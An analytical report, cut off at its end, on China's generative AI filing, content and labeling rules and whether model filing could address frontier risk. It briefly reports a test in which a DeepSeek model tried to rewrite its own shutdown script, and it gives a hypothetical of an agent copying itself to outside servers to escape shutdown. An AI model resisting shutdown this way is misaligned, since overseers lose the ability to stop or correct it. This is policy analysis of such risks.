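# China's rules on generative AI filing, content and labeling, and whether they can serve as frontier safety regulation

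## What the rules are and who enforces them

China regulates generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) mainly through rules about what a service may show the public. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to submit a chatbot or image generator for state review before offering it to people in mainland China. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also had to carry a label. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the world's first binding legal instrument specifically for generative AI. A state internet research centre counted more than 700 million generative AI users in China in June 2026, up 98 million in half a year, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts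 to application and regulation* (2026).

Officials designed the system with online content in mind, such as rumours, deepfakes, fraud and political dissent. AI models can now do much more than produce objectionable text, so the question is whether the same review could also stop a dangerous model.

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models. For instance, a model could guide someone with little laboratory training through making a pandemic virus. Loss of control is one kind of frontier risk, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside servers when its engineers try to shut it down, and keep running there.

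Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. A researcher for China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) questioned a version of R1 through OpenRouter, a third-party provider. Open release matters for regulation because, as Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* points out, a company that sells access to a model on its own servers keeps some control over how customers use it, while a company that gives the model away generally has little idea how people use it.

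### The regulator and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing system and leads on the labeling rules. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford's DigiChina project, traces the agency's history. The State Council, China's cabinet, set up its predecessor in 2011 to manage online news and propaganda. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a Communist Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, and took its present English name. In 2018 the party upgraded the group to a permanent commission. The CAC and the commission's office are now one institution with two names, and NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the CAC as the "same as" the commission's office.

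China Media Project places the CAC directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department. DigiChina, in a more detailed account, places it formally under the party's Central Committee and links it to the propaganda department through shared leadership, since the CAC's director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of that department.

Three laws, passed in 2016 and 2021, widened the CAC's powers from online content to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and suspended new user registrations. It soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. A year later it fined the company US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The CAC can therefore stop a large company's product from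 spreading within days, and outsiders may never learn exactly why. As of 2022, the agency also did not publish its organisational structure or budget.

Six other bodies issued the Interim Measures together with the CAC:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
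- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the National Radio and Television Administration

Under Article 16 of the Measures, each agency supervises generative AI within its own field. Several of these agencies are also responsible for growing the industry, which helps explain why the Measures contain a chapter encouraging its development alongside the prohibitions.

The technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. The Interim Measures are too short and broad for companies to work out from them alone how to check a model. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document covering training data, the model itself, security measures and how to assess them. A national standard followed in 2025. TC260 has also published two editions of an AI Safety Governance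 Framework, in September 2024 and September 2025, which cover a much wider range of AI risks.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to emphasizing development and *anquan* equally. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has "development and security", while Digital Policy Alert's has "development and safety", and both are acceptable. The English version of TC260's first framework, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, uses both words, with "safety" in the title and "development and security" among its opening principles.

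The Chinese word *anquan* can mean keeping hackers out of a server, preventing an accident, or keeping the Communist Party in power. Much of what Chinese regulators do about AI falls under content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unwanted material out of a system's output.

Analysts disagree about how the meaning of *anquan* is changing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the word's vagueness has allowed Chinese policy documents to begin including international concerns, even existential ones. China Media Project, which reports his view, is wary of it. It points out that the 2025 standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks, and that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to that standard. Both can be right, since the word is broad enough to cover runaway AI and separatism.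 But a Chinese promise of AI *anquan* is weak evidence unless one knows which risks are on the list and what the tests check.

### From public forums to chatbots

A generative AI service must file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (some translators write "properties" for "attributes"). The phrase predates the AI rules and appears in a regulation on internet services that the CAC issued in November 2018. Article 2 of that regulation, as translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can move people to take part in particular activities.

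Providers of such services had to assess their own security, or hire someone to do it, and send a report to the local internet regulator and the police before launch. The assessment covered real-name checks, user logs, arrangements for helping police and state security investigations, and measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The last item concerned losing control of the public, not of an AI system.

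In practice, the phrase covers most public chatbots and generators, although the 2018 list does not include chatbots and a conversation between one person and a machine is not obviously a forum. The list's catch-all is wide, and the 2018 regulation also lets city-level authorities demand an assessment by written notice. For frontier risk, it matters more that the phrase concerns a service's influence over the public and does not mention a model's capabilities. A weak poem generator with ten million users therefore fits the wording better than a highly capable chemistry model with fifty users.

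#### The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms

Regulators brought the phrase into AI through rules on recommendation systems, the software that decides what appears in a news feed or search result. The CAC issued the rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect in March 2022. Asia Society traces them to public anger over price discrimination by shopping platforms and the treatment of delivery workers. The rules let users switch recommendations off and gave platforms duties towards minors, the elderly and workers who are assigned jobs by an algorithm.

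The lasting addition was algorithm filing. Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires a provider whose service meets the trigger phrase to report its name, the type of algorithm, where it is used and a self-assessment within 10 working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. This is closer to registration than to permission, because the service is already running when the provider files. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment under other state rules. The definition of recommendation technology already included "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the registry could cover generative AI months before ChatGPT appeared.

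#### The 2022 provisions on deep synthesis

The next set of rules dealt with deepfakes, under the name "deep synthesis". The CAC issued them with the industry and police ministries in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition of deep synthesis covers text generation and question-and-answer dialogue as well as swapped faces and cloned voices.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in full from AGORA, already contained much of the later system. Providers must check users' real identities (Article 9) and review both what users enter and what the service generates (Article 10). App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessment and filing (Article 13). Tools that edit faces or voices need a security assessment, as do tools that generate other material touching on national security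 or the nation's image (Article 15). Articles 16 to 18 introduced labeling, requiring an unobtrusive mark on generated content and a conspicuous one where the public might be misled, and banning the removal of either. Article 21 lets officials ask a provider to suspend user registration or other services if they find larger "information security risks".

That last power lets officials step in because of a risk, before any particular illegal content has appeared, although the risk must still concern information security.

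#### The 2023 Interim Measures

ChatGPT then made general-purpose chatbots the main concern. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, softened it after comments from companies and scholars, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July, effective 15 August. Zou and Zhang contrast that speed with the years the national legislature can take to pass a law. They call the approach "vertical" because each type of technology gets its own rule, whereas the EU's AI Act tries to cover nearly all AI at once. They also read the word "interim" literally, since Chinese lawmakers often test an approach through rules of this rank before legislating.

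### Duties under the Interim Measures

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2), but not to research or purely internal use. A provider is anyone who offers such a service, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. Asia Society noted that this definition puts the developer of a large model in the same category as the maker of a small app built on it.

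**Content.** Article 4 of the Measures requires both providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It forbids incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, threats to national security, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. It also forbids discrimination and violations of intellectual property, privacy and reputation. It does not mention weapons or hacking by name. A regulator could probably treat instructions for making a nerve agent as a threat to national security. The article seems harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a network, because the harm comes from what the agent does and there may be no prohibited text.

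**Training data.** Article 7 requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Where people label data by hand, Article 8 requires providers to set clear rules, train the labelers and spot-check their work.

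**Responsibility for output.** Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of the content, which Zou and Zhang say was a first in Chinese regulation. Earlier rules separated content producers from technical service providers, who were liable only if they knew, or should have known, about the violation. A chatbot company now has both sets of duties. Some Chinese commentators think this is too heavy a burden, but Zou and Zhang argue that it is justified because the company's own training shapes what the model produces. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and keep records.

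**Users.** Providers must try to keep minors from becoming dependent on a service (Article 10), may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep records that identify users (Article 11), and must run a working complaints channel (Article 15). Zou and Zhang found that the rules set no route of appeal for a user whose account a provider closes by mistake.

**Labels.** Article 12 refers back to the deep synthesis provisions. The more detailed labeling measures of 2025 refer to all three earlier sets of rules, as the translation in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows.

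Article 17 of the Measures, a single sentence, requires a provider whose service has public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity to carry out a security assessment under "relevant" state rules and complete algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. It does not describe a government test of the model. Model filing, a heavier procedure in which authorities test a model before release, developed in practice around this requirement. The CAC can therefore change what the review involves without rewriting the Measures, and companies have little in the text to hold it to.

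During an inspection, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, the rules for labeling that data, and how their algorithms work. They must also give technical help (Article 19). On paper, this gives officials a fairly deep view into a model, which would be useful for studying dangerous capabilities if inspectors had the skill and the instructions to look for them.

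### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators penalize violations using higher laws, mainly those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials may issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. Violations can also lead to police penalties or criminal charges. When a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to notify other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

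Amendments to one of those higher laws, the Cybersecurity Law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised its penalties. According to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the top fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) where the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak. Operators of critical infrastructure face fines of up to 10 million yuan. A new Article 20 addresses AI directly, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power. According to National Law Review, the amendment also covers ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and security oversight, in provisions it describes as principle-based.

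A fine of 2 million yuan would have little effect on a leading AI developer. Suspension would hurt it, and so would a much larger fine under several laws together, such as the one the CAC imposed on DiDi.

The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse gives some idea of day-to-day enforcement. By early September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a Xinhua report in People's Daily. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes the rights of minors. They did not include cyberattacks or weapons. The campaign shows that China has an enforcement network that can act on online content nationwide, but because it targeted misuse, it is little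 evidence of how officials review a model before release.

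## How a generative AI model is filed before public release

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public normally files twice, once for the algorithm and once for the model. Officials test the product only during the model filing. Outsiders know about these tests mostly from lawyers, consultants and local governments.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* is the fullest account of the filing process. Its title refers to a Californian bill on frontier AI, and it was written by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points and described procedures that kept changing. A local government guide from 2025 and practitioners' accounts from 2026 confirm the outline and add some of the missing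 details.

### Which products need a full filing

Kapok, a hypothetical startup in Guangzhou, built a homework chatbot by training an open-weight model further on school textbooks. It runs the model on its own servers, so it needs a full model filing. If Kapok instead sent pupils' questions to a large company's filed model through a programming interface (API), it would probably need only application registration.

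Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, sorts products roughly as follows:

| How the product works | Usual procedure |
|---|---|
| The company trained its own model | Model filing |
| The company runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Model filing |
| The company changed a model's weights by fine-tuning | Model filing |
| The product calls a filed model through an API | Application registration |
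| The product adds prompt templates or document search to a filed model | Often application registration |
| The product calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing | Registration generally unavailable |
| Only the company's own employees use the product | Neither |

Sabio's firm sells help with filing, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties. But the main distinction between filing and registration matches the CAC's announcements, which limit registration to products that directly call a filed model.

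### Algorithm filing

Kapok starts on the CAC's filing website. It first submits details about itself, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide to all three procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Once officials approve those details, Kapok can file the algorithm. It supplies a signed commitment, a description of how it manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment and a text for publication. The published text covers how the algorithm works and where and why the company uses it.

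The CAC also collects information that it does not publish. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan examined screenshots in the filing system's user manual. They showed a form for companies to report whether their input data included biometric or identity information, and which open-source and self-built datasets they had used for training.

Kapok may have to file again if it also supplies its technology to other companies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the deep synthesis rules require both companies that serve users and companies that provide technical support to file. Baidu has one filing for its consumer chatbot, ERNIE, and another for the version it sells to businesses.

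Bit Wise's sources described algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, which is consistent with the number of filings. By April 2025 the algorithm registry held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 tools a month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which used a spreadsheet compiled for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Only 302 services had completed the more demanding model filing by the end of 2024, so the larger figure is not a count of tested models.

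### Model filing

For the second procedure, Kapok asks the Guangdong provincial internet office for a filing form and starts preparing its documents. Bit Wise lists five attachments:

- **Security self-assessment report.** Kapok reports how it checked its training data, the chatbot's answers and its safeguards. The basis is now the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national test standard in force since 1 November 2025.
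- **Service agreement.** These are the terms that users accept.
- **Annotation rules.** These tell the people who label training data how to do so, for example which of two answers to mark as better.
- **Keyword blocking list.** The service uses these words to intercept forbidden material.
- **Test question set.** Kapok supplies the questions it used to check the chatbot, including some it should refuse and some it should answer.

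The company must also describe the model. Sabio's list includes the model's architecture, version, training methods and computing resources, as well as evidence, such as licences and contracts, that the training data came from lawful sources. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the two filings also require a developer to disclose information about risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. In principle, the authorities therefore learn a good deal about a model before the public can use it.

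Kapok next sets up test accounts for the officials. Under the Guangzhou guide, some accounts should have the company's additional content filters and some should not. Testers can then tell whether the chatbot declined a question because the model learned to refuse or because a separate filter caught a forbidden word. The unfiltered accounts would also be useful for checking whether the model has dangerous knowledge, although the guide does not mention that use.

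The provincial office then reads the documents and runs a security test. If a tester gets the homework chatbot to defend Taiwanese independence, for example, the office returns the application with comments, and Kapok revises its documents or retrains the model and resubmits. Bit Wise's sources said some cases involved several rounds of fine-tuning. Another cause of delay, according to Sabio, is that the documents describe a safeguard that is missing from the product or does not work.

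When the provincial regulator is satisfied, it sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. If Kapok passes, it receives a filing number. If it fails at this stage, it must restart the model filing. The CAC adds successful services to a public list, and Kapok must show the model's name and filing number prominently in its product or on the product's details page.

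The process can take several months, and Sabio knows of no guaranteed national timetable. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They also said the city led the country with 216 filed models. A provincial office may therefore have mixed motives, because it tests the models while officials in its city take pride in how many pass.

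#### After the number arrives

Regulators and providers stay in some contact after a model launches. Bit Wise compares this to Chinese regulators' ongoing communication with online content platforms. Sabio adds that a provider must reassess its model after a significant update and notify the authorities when its filing information changes.

It is unclear how thoroughly officials review updates. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records only one change to an existing filing in two months, although more than 1,100 services were then on the list. AI companies update their models far more often than that. Officials may be reviewing updates without publishing the reviews, or most updates may not count as changes to the filing, in which case a model could become considerably more capable under the same filing number.

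#### Application registration

If Kapok had built its chatbot on someone else's filed model, the local internet office would have handled the registration. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a security assessment report in that case, but it still requires the service agreement, keyword list, test questions and test accounts. Kapok would have received a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

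The lighter treatment makes sense because officials have already tested the underlying model. Kapok would still be responsible for its own filters, user agreement and complaints channel. If Kapok later fine-tuned the model, it would probably have to go through the full procedure.

### Who runs the official tests

According to the Guangzhou guide, Guangdong province runs a security test, and the national CAC then does a technical review. Practice may differ elsewhere. In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the documents to Beijing, and Sabio says no single public checklist covers every province.

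Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Neither the Guangzhou guide nor the practitioners writing in 2026 identify them. They could be specialist AI laboratories or firms that mostly moderate social media. The difference matters a great deal for frontier risk, because a firm with the political knowledge to check whether a chatbot insults a national leader may lack the cybersecurity experts needed to check whether it can help someone break into a power company's network.

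The CAC's own expertise is also hard to judge. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAC officials meeting with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, showed so little technical understanding of algorithms that the company's staff resorted to explaining them with metaphors. But he writes that the regulators have since evolved, so the story is weak evidence about the people reviewing models in 2026.

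The CAC does not publish the questions its testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be central. Evidence from 2026 supports that expectation. Yin and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, report that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign services, partly because these services often lack controls on prohibited content and ways to promote "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically approved material.

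The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures could have given the police a larger role in filing, because it referred to an older assessment for new technologies, which also involved the public security authorities. The final version dropped that reference, and Bit Wise found that the CAC alone enforces model filing.

### Registration or licence

The Chinese word for filing, *beian* (备案), traditionally means putting something on record. Sheehan notes that China has such systems for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car, and that they are explicitly not licensing systems. Algorithm filing started the same way, with companies filing after launch.

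Two scholars have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how this registration system has been applied to generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Bit Wise quotes, reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

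For companies that run their own public models, the evidence favours Sheehan's view. The authorities get access before launch, test the model, send it back for changes and issue a filing number only once they approve. The Guangzhou guide is especially useful evidence because it is an official document that describes this sequence as the normal procedure, rather than an account based on what a few lawyers remembered in 2024.

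Launching without a number is also risky. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Sabio reports that the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse targeted missing filings and registrations, among other things. Enforcement is selective, however, and the harshest case Yin and colleagues mention concerns content. The founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic material the service generated.

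Zhang's description fits application registration much better. Local offices handle registration, and applicants do not submit a security assessment report. By 31 October 2026, 955 applications or functions had been registered this way, so her account describes a large part of the Chinese market, though not how new models are approved. How regulators treat the models themselves matters more for frontier risk.

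Model filing works as a licence in practice, but it gives companies fewer protections than a licence holder would usually expect. A formal licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and written reasons for a refusal. The Interim Measures provide none of these for model filing, whereas algorithm filing does set a deadline for officials. This gives the CAC more freedom to decide what to require.

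### How many services file, and how closely officials can look

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed model filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 by 31 October 2026.

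The pace of filings picked up during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* covers January and February, and its next notice covers March and April. The figures for May and June are calculated by subtraction from Sabio's totals for the end of June.

| Period | New model filings | Per month | New application registrations | Per month |
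|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 105 at most | 9 at most |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 | 23 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 | 49 | 25 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 60 | 68 | 34 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 133 | 67 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 112 |

In the autumn of 2026, the national CAC was approving about three models every working day, more than three times the rate of 2024. If an average filing takes two months, as Beijing says it now does in the city, about 130 successful applications are under review at any one time. If it takes four months, the figure is closer to 270. Neither figure includes applications that are never approved.

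The number of reviewers is not public, so any estimate of the time each model gets is a guess. If the national CAC had 30 people working only on these reviews, each successful model would get about nine days of one person's time, including any repeat tests. That is enough to run a long list of questions and try to trick the model by hand. It does not seem enough to study seriously what each model could do for a hacker or someone trying to make biological weapons.

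A weakness of this calculation is that reviewers need not spend equal time on every model. The list includes many specialised services as well as the country's strongest general models. Officials could approve a bank's customer assistant in an afternoon and spend a month on the next DeepSeek model, and the published totals would be the same. Provincial offices and outside testers also share the work.

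One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering limiting full reviews to higher-risk models. That August, the agency's head publicly promised to simplify the process. The volume has since grown a lot, while Beijing's average filing time has halved. More staff, better-prepared companies or shallower checks could each explain this, and outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

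#### Why nobody can count refusals

The CAC publishes only successful filings. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and applies again. The Guangzhou guide describes a similar process, in which a company files again after an unsuccessful national review. Some companies may keep reapplying for a long time, and others may quietly give up.

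Comparing the list with the number of models in the country doesn't show much about how strict the review is either. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. But academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Other developers may have been waiting for a decision or selling only to businesses. So the remaining 55 percent can't be treated as a refusal rate, and a long list of approvals doesn't show that the review is lenient. The public record also doesn't show whether officials have ever held back a model because of a dangerous capability.

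### App stores check the paperwork

App stores' duty to check filings dates from the deep synthesis provisions. An early sign of enforcement came two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. The operator told developers that their apps lacked required permits, including one from the industry ministry.

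These checks are becoming routine. Yin and colleagues write that app stores must verify compliance before they list an AI service. In November 2026 Apple added a page for this purpose to App Store Connect, its website for submitting apps. According to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), the page covers apps in mainland China that generate or synthesise content, such as chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps.

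A developer that uses another company's technology may also have to upload an authorisation or usage agreement, which helps Apple connect the app to the filed model behind it. The page also accepts security assessment records and reports if a feature needs an assessment. Apple has been through the filing process itself, and Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, joined the CAC's list in July 2026.

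With these checks, a small developer that the CAC would never have noticed can lose access to iPhone users because it has no number. Apple can compare that number with the public list in seconds, but it would be much harder to find out whether the app uses the model named in its documents, or whether the company has replaced that model with a stronger one since officials tested it.

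## The case that the filing system can be extended to frontier risk

Several analysts think China could use model filing to address frontier risks with few additions to the system. To stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, a regulator needs access to it before release, and the CAC already gets access to chatbots before launch. On this view, the CAC mostly needs to run different tests.

Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that a licensing system could become a stronger tool for governing frontier risk than a simple register, because it lets officials decide which models go online. Other writers developed the idea in 2026, after an American model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking.

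### A Chinese Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released that model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 podcast, discusses what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built such a model. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) had predicted one by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027.

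One guest, Matt Sheehan, thinks China has built the infrastructure to handle this about as smoothly as a country can. He expects the CAC to "bolt" cyber tests onto the pre-release tests it already requires. If capabilities jumped suddenly, he expects a staged release, first to ministries and critical infrastructure, then to large companies, then to everyone else, perhaps eventually with open weights. The other guest, Kevin Xu of the newsletter Interconnected, thinks a government agency would start any such programme and choose its members, whereas Anthropic itself chose the members of Glasswing.

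Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an August 2026 essay for Compliance Week, makes a similar argument and contrasts China's system with three American measures from June 2026:

- On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before release.
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.
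- On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly on 9 July.

Hogue-Spears argues that the release requirements China published in 2023 would need only a few additions to cover frontier risk. Companies would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities in their filings. Officials would watch more closely when a company retrained a model or connected it to new tools. They could also attach conditions to a filing that limit who may use the model.

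The comparison is somewhat generous to China. Washington improvised, but it did hold back powerful models, whereas no public case shows the CAC delaying a model because of a dangerous capability. Chinese lines of authority may also be less clear than they look. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of model evaluation or release decisions, and says China has a parallel problem. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI cyber tools in October 2026. Those controls would operate outside the CAC's filing system.

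The case for extending the system rests on five things China already has. Each works for content but would have to meet further conditions to work for dangerous capabilities.

### The power to delay a launch

The CAC has already made companies wait to release models. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that some held them back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that other companies looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications.

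For this power to extend to frontier risk, officials need grounds to stop a model that has passed every content test. Sheehan concedes that the required tests do not include cyber. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked what would prevent an ambitious company from publishing a model that could hack. Sheehan replied that the CAC is in constant contact with companies and that, at least a year or two earlier, it was calling in their policy staff every week. He said it would be "very bold and self-destructive" for a company to surprise the agency. Xu said no Chinese company had ever skipped the advance notice or registration before a public release.

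This answer describes the behavior of large Chinese companies well, but it relies more on their fear of the regulator than on any rule about hacking. Hogue-Spears thinks the legal gap is small because extending the filing system would require new standards but no new legal theory. That seems right for services offered to the public, because the Interim Measures leave the content of the security assessment to other rules.

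Officials must also care enough about the new threat to delay a leading company's best model. Sheehan expects a change once the party sees AI-enabled cyberattacks as equivalent to the content threats it already polices. Officials appear to be moving in that direction. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model in the CAC's journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first of six AI risks Chen listed was the threat to political and ideological security.

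### Access before release

Reviewers already receive test accounts and API access, so they can check political content by asking the model a question and reading the answer. To test hacking, they would have to build a simulated company network, give the model tools, let it work for hours and judge how far it got. Xu says the new ability of Mythos-level models is carrying out projects of 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours and weeks. Reviewers could run such tests with their existing access if they could use the model heavily enough and had the staff.

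Sheehan also concedes that companies historically have not had to hand over a model's weights. He answers that officials still get API access and accounts to test with. This is mostly enough for a model that stays on the company's servers, because customers don't have the weights either.

The case is less convincing for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and a reviewer with only API access cannot do the same. Safeguards around the model can also hide problems. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 percent of the time without them. Unfiltered test accounts, which Guangzhou already asks for, would let reviewers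 test a model without its filters, but not after retraining.

### Companies used to retesting

Chinese developers already run large sets of test questions, submit the results and fine-tune their models when officials object. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Kodama, 2025) argues that if the state can make companies prove that their models withstand 31 mostly censorship-related risks, it can also make them test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

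The state could probably order such tests, but acting on the results would be harder. When a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan, its developer can train it to refuse and lose little commercial value. The skills that let a model break into a network also help it find bugs, which customers want it to do. The developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, but might also have to restrict who uses it. Hogue-Spears expects such restrictions, with controlled testing at trusted institutions, monitored APIs instead of downloads, real-name registration and usage logs, and a reduced consumer version later.

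Companies would also have to learn a kind of testing that few of them now report. Sheehan concedes that Chinese frontier companies' testing for extreme risks is far less extensive and sophisticated than that of American ones. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026, and for only nine at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately.

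Kodama concedes the same weakness and sees it as a reason for regulators to intervene. He wrote in 2025 that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, but DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026.

Another concession is that, according to Sheehan, companies do not run the full set of tests for every new version, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have filed far fewer models than they have released for download. The closer checks on retrained models that Hogue-Spears proposes would address this, though officials would need a way to tell a minor update from a dangerous one.

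### Tests that a committee can revise

TC260 can change the required tests without waiting for a new law. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, offer the most detailed proposal for using this power. They would make approval depend on two additions:

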